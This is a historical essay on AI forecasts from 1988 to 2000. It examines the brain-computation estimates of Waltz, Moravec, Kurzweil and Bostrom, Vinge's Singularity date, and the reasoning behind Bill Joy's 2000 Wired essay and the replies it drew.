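In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus*, the computer scientist David Waltz explained why adding rules might never be enough. The rule that birds can fly, for example, needs exceptions for penguins and ostriches, but also for dead birds, birds with pinioned wings, birds with their feet in cement, and birds that have learned from electric shocks not to try. One can always imagine a situation in which a general rule fails, which McCarthy had named the qualification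 problem. Human experts could not simply supply the missing rules, because they were often unaware of using any.

One response was to encode far more knowledge. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down by hand the everyday facts that programs like MYCIN lacked. He was betting that a program with enough common sense could use it in cases its specialised rules did not cover. DARPA planned a smaller effort of the same kind, with expert systems of 30,000 rules. Waltz thought that coding a whole intelligent system by hand would be too slow and unreliable. He cited the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who had found that adding people does not speed up a software project and, in Waltz's account, put the best team size at about five.

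John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed in a 1986 paper that programs could instead escape brittleness by learning. His systems still consisted of rules, but the rules competed. Rules that contributed to success gained strength, and the program combined parts of strong rules to make new ones, much as breeding combines genes. The program could therefore adapt to cases its designer had not foreseen, provided it got some signal of success or failure. In 2000, Holland still objected that faster hardware did not supply the missing software.

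Daniel Hillis, the designer of a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, bred programs for sorting numbers by letting the more accurate and efficient ones produce offspring. After tens of thousands of generations he had very efficient programs, but he admitted in Daedalus that he did not understand in detail how they worked. Sorting suits this method because a computer can score each attempt immediately. An intelligent machine would often have to learn from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. Waltz considered this kind of learning promising but still an unsolved problem.

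Waltz wanted parallel hardware because it made other kinds of program practical. He and Craig Stanfill used the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 small processors, to diagnose patients without medical rules. Each processor held the record of one past patient. The system compared a new patient with all of them at once and proposed the diagnosis of the closest matches. Waltz and Stanfill could teach it simply by adding more cases. But it ignored patients' histories, and it could not work out that a dose should depend on a patient's weight, though a single rule could have covered this. Waltz concluded that such systems would work best combined with conventional AI.

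### Waltz's date for brain-level hardware

Waltz's brain-equivalent estimate came from the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, writing in the same issue. Schwartz assumed 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 inputs that it combines 100 times a second. He allowed 10 million elementary operations per second for each neuron, or 10^18 for the whole brain. This was a million times the figure Moravec had used in 1976. Schwartz warned that a rate many orders of magnitude lower might be enough if someone discovered what the brain was computing.

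Waltz converted this into bits and found that $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputers, would buy a set of five Connection Machines about four million times slower than a brain. He then assumed computers would meet DARPA's goal of a thousandfold speedup in ten years, or one doubling a year. Closing the gap would take about 22 doublings, and therefore about 22 years. Waltz allowed 25 and gave 2012 as the date. With a doubling every 18 months, the same calculation gives about 2021.

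Memory would take longer. Waltz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10^16 bytes, which would have cost $20 trillion at the time. Memory had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, so the price would fall to $20 million in thirty years, by 2017.

Waltz's date for processing power was too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Waltz had treated DARPA's goal as a growth rate and expected that rate to hold for more than twice as long as DARPA had planned.

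He expected machine intelligence to come later than the hardware, because he thought that understanding the mind, gathering its knowledge and engineering the software would probably take until well after 2017. Even a machine with the right structure might need twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment.

Waltz still thought hardware mattered a lot. He called the computers AI had used so far "puny" and was not surprised that they had not shown intelligence. But he also expected hardware to be the easiest part of the job. The change of mind he published was about programs. As a graduate student in the late 1960s, he had seen almost everyone in AI accept that thinking was a search through possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb. By 1988 he believed this idea owed much to the conventional computer, which made such programs easy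 to write. On this account, conventional computers had held AI back both by being slow and by encouraging researchers to think of intelligence as search.

Waltz was also a senior scientist at Thinking Machines, the company that sold the Connection Machine, so he had a commercial interest in the view that AI needed parallel computers. Others in the issue drew different lessons. Seymour Papert of MIT thought researchers were wasting money and effort on practical applications of neural networks, the brain-inspired programs that Waltz hoped parallel machines would make useful. Anya Hurlbert and Tomaso Poggio, also at MIT, wrote that vision had proved harder to recreate than the most sophisticated mathematical reasoning, and that AI was closer to replacing doctors than gardeners. The editor found little consensus about what the field had achieved or could promise. These few essays are weak evidence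 that the disappointments of the 1980s weakened belief in hardware across the profession, and Waltz, at least, still forecast a new date for brain-level hardware.

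## The revised forecasts of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, 1988 to 2005

David Waltz based his 1988 forecast of brain-level hardware on an estimate of how much work each neuron does. In *Mind Children*, published the same year, Hans Moravec instead picked one small part of the nervous system that programmers already knew how to imitate, worked out how much computing the imitation needed, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He revised the calculation a decade later, and other forecasters used the new figure as their low estimate.

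### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described it as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, with about 100 million neurons. A million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. He then reasoned as follows:

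1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

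This was a better argument than his 1976 one because its first three steps describe programs that existed, whereas nobody had written most of the thousand visual operators in the earlier argument.

The fourth step is much weaker. Moravec's own dimensions give the retina a volume of up to 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain could be as little as 30,000 times as large. That factor of three changes the date by only two or three years. The assumption that the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina is a bigger concern. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation" that would have to do until someone found a better one.

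Anders Sandberg raised the problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998). The retina is unusually regular and highly optimised, and he thought neuron counts a better basis for comparison than volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but his argument implies that it was too large, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS. He also made a separate estimate from signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, which was a hundred times higher than Moravec's, at 10^16.

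Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as big, using the same amount of material and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than average tissue, and that he used it only because he had no other structure with a convincing computer equivalent.

The estimate also assumes very good software. Divided among 100 billion neurons, 10^14 operations per second is 1,000 per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed instead that efficient programs would reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Programmers had such programs for the retina but not for most of the brain.

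Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS when it played chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If the brain performed 10^16 operations per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of one three-thousandth, which is about as plausible.

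### A higher estimate and the same date

Moravec's 2004 retrospective covers three estimates of the brain's power, each ten times the one before. The table combines it with his earlier forecasts.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 1974 | 10^12 | Switching in the brain and in circuits | A million single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
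| Late 1970s | 10^12 | The same | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Paper of 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 home computer | In the 2020s |
| *Robot* (1999) | 10^14 | The same | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The accounts differ in some details. *Mind Children* forecast a personal computer with human-equivalent power in about 40 years, or around 2028, whereas Moravec remembered a $10,000 machine, which in 1988 was the price of a workstation. He also recalled getting 10^13 operations per second for the brain by scaling up an estimate of 10^9 for the retina. The same calculation gives only 10^12 with the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, so he must have used different counts in 1988.

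Between the two books, Moravec raised the estimate tenfold and cut the price tenfold. The second forecast required a hundred times as much computing power per dollar as the first, by roughly the same date. At 18 months per doubling, that would have delayed the date by ten years. He kept roughly the same date because his chart of computer prices showed computing power per dollar growing faster. It had doubled every two years until about 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s, and it now seemed to be doubling every year.

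A personal computer of 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, a millionth of Moravec's target, so speed had to double 20 times. Computers would reach the target in 2017 if speed doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. His forecast of "before 2030" was therefore a fairly cautious reading of his own data, provided that growth did not return to its older, slower pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used Moravec's record as a warning against forecasts of this kind.

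Moravec had also stopped asking for a crash programme. In 1974 he had used his estimate to argue for spending billions of dollars at once, but his later forecast gave him a reason to wait. When the commentator David Villa asked in 1998 why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a supercomputer just to prove that machine intelligence was possible, Moravec answered that it would cost hundreds of millions, that few people with money believed in it, and that computers were improving exponentially anyway. He was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

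### Did robots improve because computers did?

Moravec compared the machines that half a century of research had produced to insects. He explained the slow progress by saying that AI had "marked time" for thirty of those years. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of a chapter of *Robot*, lists the cost of the field's computers as $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. All of them ran at about one MIPS. The power available to a single program rose only after 1990, reaching 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997.

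Results then improved. In 1980 a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course. In the 1990s robot vehicles drove across whole countries with little help. According to Moravec, a computer speed of one MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

Timing alone cannot show that faster computers were the cause, but he had two better pieces of evidence. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the stall, and chess programs went from hopeless in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. Chess was therefore something like a control group, since it kept its computing power and kept improving. But chess is a favourable case, because a chess program can use extra speed directly to search more moves ahead.

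His other evidence was programs that worked, but slowly. By 1998 vision programs could find three-dimensional objects in clutter in about an hour at 10 MIPS, so a 10,000 MIPS machine would need less than four seconds. McCarthy had asked for this kind of demonstration in 1976. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and found a proof that mathematicians had sought for sixty years. At one MIPS it would have taken nearly five years.

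But programs were improving along with the machines. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Moravec cited, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. An even better example comes from his own laboratory, where in 1992 he found tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping a hundredfold. His desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS that year, and in 2000 he was using 1,000 MIPS, a fiftyfold increase. Without the tricks, the program he ran in 2000 would have needed 100,000 MIPS. Better programming therefore contributed at least as much here as better hardware. Faster machines may have helped him find the tricks, but that can't be determined from the timing either.

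The stall is also only a partial explanation. In 1990 one MIPS cost about $1,000, so a laboratory that still had $10 million could have bought at most 10,000 MIPS. That would have helped robot vision a great deal, but Moravec thought a human mind required ten thousand times more.

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, examined what the argument implied. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, he wrote, the field should fire most of its researchers and give the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest computer anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to show that the speed of those machines had stalled too. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990.

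Moravec had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it because his mapping program spent its time moving data between processors. Two ordinary workstations would have done as well. To examine the effect of firing most researchers, he worked out a small model in which 1,000 researchers share $200 million a year, half for salaries and half for computers, and the cost of computing halves annually. Each researcher starts with 100 MIPS and reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If only ten researchers remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, they reach that level in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. This was a significant concession, since it makes progress depend on the number of experiments as well as the speed of the machines.

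Hanson also objected that although chess, speech and vision had improved with computer speed, many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason for faster machines to help with those. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but maintained that, for the time being, computing power was what limited progress.

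The Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch was surprised by the emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had also advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, he recalled, "and not much came out of it". He thought AI needed speed but also had to solve older problems, such as how to represent complex knowledge and common sense. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak.

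Hanson wrote that Moravec's paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about when AI would arrive. But the paper appeared in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, whose readers were more sympathetic than most. Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at a date within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable.

### Vinge's thirty years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, followed by change so rapid that nobody could foresee its results. He called that point the Singularity. He based the date largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec. Because enthusiasts had been predicting AI within thirty years for three decades, he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it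 happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought that writing the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", in which case machine intelligence would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described how the forecast could fail altogether. Engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s and machine intelligence would never appear.

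He recorded a rare sample of opinion on the size of the gap, from a workshop on how to build a thinking machine that Waltz's company, Thinking Machines, held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. At 18 months per doubling, a gap of a thousand would take 15 years to close and a gap of ten billion would take 50. The participants were hardly typical of the profession, since they had come to discuss how to build such a machine.

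The majority's range for brain-level hardware, 2002 to 2032, was almost the same as Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence. Vinge had therefore left very little time for the false starts he expected, unless the hardware came early. The thirty years he gave in his essay ended in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

### Kurzweil's dates and Bostrom's range

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and speech recognisers, estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections instead of comparing it with a working program. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), one of the books that alarmed the computer scientist Bill Joy, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy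 that much computing power in about twenty years. By *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he had settled on 10^16 calculations per second, which he told Forbes in *Long Live AI* (2005) would cost $1,000 by around 2020.

Kurzweil expected computing power to grow faster, which would at least partly offset the delay implied by a figure 200 times higher. He plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900 and argued that the doubling time was getting shorter. He therefore worried little about errors in the brain estimate. When a critic suggested in 2000 that he had underestimated the brain's complexity, he answered that an error of a factor of a thousand would add nine years, and a factor of a billion, 26. Those delays assume that the computing power a dollar buys will double about every eleven months for decades.

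After the second book, Computerworld listed his dates:

- By 2020, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second.
- By 2025, computers can simulate an entire human brain.
- By 2030, machine intelligence matches the range and subtlety of human intelligence, and $1,000 buys a thousand times the power of a brain.
- In 2045 comes the Singularity.

The last date came from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. Kurzweil put the combined power of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s the world would spend $10^12 a year on computers and $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, so one year's production would equal that total. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. He considered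 this change large enough to call a singularity.

These figures are hard to fit on one curve. Power per $1,000 would rise only tenfold between 2020 and the early 2030s and then a billionfold by the mid-2040s, which is a doubling every five or six months. The figures also conflict with the list in Computerworld, where $1,000 already buys about 10^19 in 2030. AI Impacts found no reason why the transformation should come only at a factor of a billion, since machines equal to all of humanity would presumably have disrupted a great deal already.

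Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he remarked that far fewer people doubted the hardware than when his 1999 book came out, and that people now argued about the software instead. He expected researchers to get the software by reverse engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produced were doubling every year, and that scientists were quickly turning the data from each region into working models. He predicted that by the late 2020s they would have modelled enough of the brain to build a machine that could pass Turing's test, and he bet that one would do so by 2029.

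The weak point is the step from data to understanding. A scanner with twice the resolution produces more data, but it may not bring anyone twice as close to a working model of thought. AI Impacts also pointed out that Kurzweil never measured progress in understanding in years, so he could not show that the software would be ready in time for the hardware. Jaron Lanier and others criticized the software forecast on different grounds. If a machine passes Kurzweil's test by 2029, it may well do so without the brain scans. Researchers claimed a pass in 2025 for GPT-4.5, a language model that learned from text.

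The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the low and high estimates side by side. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure. For the upper one he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result down to 10^17. He started from the fastest supercomputer of 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12, and used doubling times of 12 and 18 months:

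| Brain estimate | Supercomputer at 12 months | Supercomputer at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines. He relied on neuroscience for the software, as Kurzweil did, and offered "a wild guess" that researchers would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012.

Bostrom used Moravec's one-MIPS argument to dismiss the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded" then because the hardware was far too weak. This conclusion follows only if every intelligent program needs at least as much computing power as the brain is estimated to have, which McCarthy denied.

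Computing hardware reached the forecast speeds on schedule. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10^17 operations per second in 2018. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half and explained that he had only meant to outline the case for expecting it by then.

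### What $1,000 buys

Moravec and Kurzweil made their forecasts for a $1,000 machine, and whether they were right depends on what counts as an operation. In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5080, at a list price of $999 for the card alone. The table gives its peak speeds from Nvidia's specifications. For comparison, the first row gives a rough estimate for a sixteen-core desktop processor that cost about $650, assuming 5 billion cycles a second and four instructions per cycle.

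| Kind of operation | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (desktop processor) | 3 × 10^11 | 1/300 | 1/30,000 |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 9 × 10^11 | 1/110 | 1/11,000 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 5.6 × 10^13 | About half | 1/180 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 1.1 × 10^14 | Equal | 1/90 |
| 4-bit matrix arithmetic | 9 × 10^14 | 9 times | 1/11 |
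| 4-bit matrix arithmetic, skipping zeros | 1.8 × 10^15 | 18 times | 1/6 |

The highest speed figure for the card is 2,000 times the lowest. Arithmetic on short numbers needs fewer transistors, so a chip can do more of it at once. The matrix circuits are faster still because they do little except multiply numbers and add up the results. Nvidia counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, where Moravec might have counted one instruction.

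The card's figures are the right ones to use for work like the retina's. Detecting an edge means multiplying and adding the values of neighbouring pixels. This needs little precision, and thousands of circuits can do it at the same time. By those figures, Moravec's forecast came true about five years before his deadline. The forecast in *Mind Children* came true even earlier. By J. Storrs Hall's figures for 2009, five graphics cards costing $2,500 would have supplied 10^13 operations per second.

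But Moravec took his MIPS ratings from benchmarks that run a mixture of ordinary programs. By that measure, $1,000 still buys only between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a per cent of a brain's computing power, depending on the program. Ordinary instructions have become about 3,000 times cheaper since the 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997, so the number a dollar buys has doubled every 29 months instead of every 12. At that rate, the remaining 300-fold fall in price would take another twenty years.

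Moravec knew about this ambiguity. He had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. In 1998 one of his commentators, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, proposed getting round the problem by adding cheap reprogrammable chips to an ordinary computer. He guessed that 256 of them, at $20 each, could match Deep Blue. Programmable graphics cards later filled much the same role. With them, the hardware forecast looks good if intelligence consists mostly of simple arithmetic that a machine can do in parallel, and much worse otherwise.

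Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was wrong by every measure. In 2025, even the highest performance figure for a $999 card was less than a fifth of the 10^16 calculations per second he had predicted.

Memory fell further behind. Moravec had allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and he was pleased that this gave the brain one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio that computers had kept since the 1940s. By that ratio, a machine with the card's 32-bit speed should have 56 terabytes. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 3,500 times less, so a program that needed all the data Moravec thought the synapses stored would not fit on it.

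## Bill Joy's change of mind, 1998 to 2000

Bill Joy is unusual among the readers of Moravec and Kurzweil because he wrote down what he had believed before he read them. He co-founded Sun Microsystems, which made workstations and servers, and was its chief scientist. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design three microprocessor architectures. In 1997 President Clinton appointed him co-chairman of an advisory committee on high-performance computing, according to a biographical note in Walker's interview with him.

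In April 2000 *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule). Joy gave approximate dates for the main steps in his change of mind, so readers can check how much of the change came from a hardware projection.

### From science fiction to 2030

Before the autumn of 1998, Joy thought of sentient robots as science fiction. Then he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference where both had spoken. Kurzweil, continuing an argument with the philosopher John Searle, said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. In Joy's account, neither asked whether anyone could write the software.

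Joy had heard such talk before, but never from an inventor whose record he respected so much. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which was about to come out. Around the time Joy was showing it to friends, he also found Moravec's *Robot*, and both books made him uneasy.

But he still expected the hardware to stop improving. He knew Moore's law from his work designing processors, and he believed it might last only until about 2010, when chips would start to reach physical limits. He was not sure that a new technology would arrive in time to replace them. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single atoms and molecules replace the transistors printed on silicon, had become practical. Joy now thought that computers could match or beat Moore's law for another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably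 be able to build machines "in quantity" that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

A million is about 2^20, and twenty doublings at 18 months each take 30 years. If growth had stopped in 2010, computing power would have doubled only 6.7 times, a hundredfold gain. Hasslacher's news therefore raised the gain Joy expected by a factor of ten thousand.

Joy called the millionfold gain "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", but it was enough only for Moravec's estimate of the computing power equivalent to a brain. A personal computer of 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, so one of 2000 would have run at about 400 MIPS if speed doubled every 18 months. A million times that is 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is four times Moravec's estimate but only a fiftieth of the figure in the book Kurzweil gave Joy. Reaching Kurzweil's figure would take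 another eight or nine years at the same rate. If growth had ended in 2010, the personal computer would have stopped at 4 × 10^10 operations per second, 2,500 times too slow even for Moravec's estimate. With molecular electronics, a machine at the price of a personal computer would reach that estimate before 2030 rather than never.

Joy's change of mind about Moore's law made no such difference for more expensive machines. Jim Gray estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1999 needed only five more doublings to match the brain, which would have taken until about 2007. So even under Joy's old view, a few laboratories could have had brain-level computers before Moore's law reached its limit. Joy's essay does not consider this. He had a reason to focus on cheap machines, since he mainly feared technologies that could copy themselves and that small groups could use. But he also asked how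 soon anyone could build an intelligent robot, and one supercomputer might be enough for that.

Joy dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil, more than six months before he heard from Hasslacher about the hardware. Respect for Kurzweil seems to have made him take the idea of intelligent machines seriously, and the hardware news then removed his main technical reason for thinking them remote. Joy himself credited the hardware, writing that intelligent machines had always seemed very far off, but "with the prospect of human-level computing power in about 30 years" it occurred to him that he might be making tools for the technology that would replace humanity. He wrote this afterward, in an essay meant to alarm people, so it is better evidence of what he thought had persuaded him than of what actually had.

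### The same software, a different conclusion

Joy reported no change in his view of software. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and wrote that they were "not nearly there yet". He had made even less progress in making them simple to use. In his work on programs and processors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, because the systems were so fragile and plainly unable to think. He mentioned no program that had made him reconsider this. Molecular circuits would run existing programs faster, but he gave no reason to expect better programs.

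Joy had earlier seen the fragility of software as one reason to think that machine intelligence was remote, but in the essay he treated it as a reason to expect that machine intelligence would turn out badly. His struggle to build reliable software suggested to him that people overestimate their "design abilities", and he thought it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people had so much trouble with relatively simple things.

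But engineers who overestimate their abilities may also fail to build the intelligent machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good engineers have a 60 per cent chance of building an intelligent robot by 2030, and a 40 per cent chance of losing control of it if they do. The risk of disaster is then 24 per cent. With worse engineers, the chance of success might fall to 30 per cent and the chance of losing control might rise to 70 per cent, which would make the risk 21 per cent. Bad engineering can therefore leave the danger about the same or even reduce it, but Joy considered only its effect on control.

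His argument works better if "fragile" just means unreliable. A word processor that crashes once a day is still a word processor, and an intelligent machine might have many faults and still be intelligent. Brittleness in McCarthy's sense is a different problem. When MYCIN was given a case of cholera, it worked exactly as designed, but its programmers hadn't planned for such a case. A robot that looks after itself and makes copies of itself would face unplanned cases every day, so a brittle one would probably soon fail. Joy had learned a lot about unreliability from working mostly on operating systems and networks, but that experience gave him no reason to think anyone was close to fixing brittleness.

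The inference could still hold if people can produce an intelligent machine without designing it in detail. Daniel Hillis had already bred sorting programs that worked very well but that he did not fully understand. Engineers using a process like that might produce intelligence even if they were too poor at design to control the result. Joy came close to this argument when he wrote that replicating and evolving processes were about to become "realms of human endeavor". But he did not say how such a process would produce a mind, and in 2000 the best examples were still as narrow as sorting numbers. The argument is easier to make for genetic engineering, where the engineer starts with an organism that already works. GPT-4.5 is a much better example than any Joy had, because it learned from text instead of following rules that people had written.

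### Hillis and the published replies

Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Hillis, whose knowledge of the information and physical sciences he respected more than anyone's. Joy went through the passages in the two books that still troubled him. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Hillis's answer surprised Joy, though perhaps it shouldn't have, since Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as saying he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Hillis was addressing whether to worry about Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with robots. Joy did not record Hillis's opinion on when anyone would have the software, though Hillis would have been a good person to ask because he had designed one of the most powerful parallel computers of the 1980s.

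Joy's essay got a large and mostly friendly response. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post from that June, counted 85 replies in the magazine's July issue. Its writer had hoped that readers would attack Joy and was disappointed that most were favourable. Many of the readers published in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) praised Joy for raising the dangers but did not comment on the forecast. Some deferred to his record, much as he had deferred to Kurzweil's. Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, wrote that Joy had known almost twenty years before nearly everyone else that the world would be built around the Internet, so perhaps people should spend more time on the issues he had raised.

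A few correspondents brought up software. Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at a University of California institute on global conflict, pointed out that nobody had yet produced a word processor without bugs or landed one probe safely on Mars, and that her health insurer needed four people to process a $50 claim. She concluded that Joy's apocalypse was a very long way off. Joy had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from similar evidence. Rich Gold, a manager at the Xerox research centre PARC, also complained that his "tribe" could not write bug-free software, but he was warning about its eagerness to make new things with every new technology. He found robots less worrying than genetic engineering.

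The most direct objection to the hardware argument came from Davies (2000), a graduate student in intelligent systems at Georgia Tech. His three-sentence letter, published in *Letters to the Editor*, said that much of the most advanced AI research did not even tax the computers it already had. He thought the bottleneck was the understanding of intelligence "at a process level", which was also McCarthy's position in 1976. The observation about computers is weaker evidence than it looks, since researchers tend to choose problems that their machines can handle, as Robin Hanson had noticed in 1998. Still, if Davies was right about his own field, faster machines would not have helped its researchers with the work they were doing.

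The best-known reply came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox and director of PARC, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) argued mainly that Joy had ignored society's influence on technology. They wrote that protests, regulation and treaties had drastically slowed nuclear power, and that consumers were doing the same to genetically modified food. They also denied that intelligent robots were close. Robots could not learn "in any significant way", they wrote, and without learning would lack common sense for a long time. Despite Deep Blue's win at chess, they thought computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old.

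Brown and Duguid's remark about learning was too strong even in 2000, because speech recognisers already learned from recordings. But these systems learned only to recognise speech, so the comparison with a five-year-old was fair. Brown and Duguid did not say when it would stop being fair.

Brown and Duguid did not dispute Joy's million either. They objected to his next step, which they compared to counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", where a forecaster sees the first step and assumes that the rest are trivial. One of their examples was Joy's move from a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that could copy itself to a species of robots. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), added two earlier forecasts about nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home, and dismissed the remaining problems as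 "difficulties of detail". In 1974 experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

These cases barely weaken Joy's hardware projection, because Moore's law was based on more than thirty years of measurements and Langer's household reactor had none to support it. They are more relevant to Joy's assumption that intelligence would follow once the hardware arrived. Nobody had comparable measurements of machines' progress in common sense, and Brown and Duguid placed human-like AI among the technologies that were always expected soon.

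Some of the press had the same doubt. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark but was cynical about a robotic world arriving within a lifetime. It cited the "relative failure of artificial intelligence" as a lesson.

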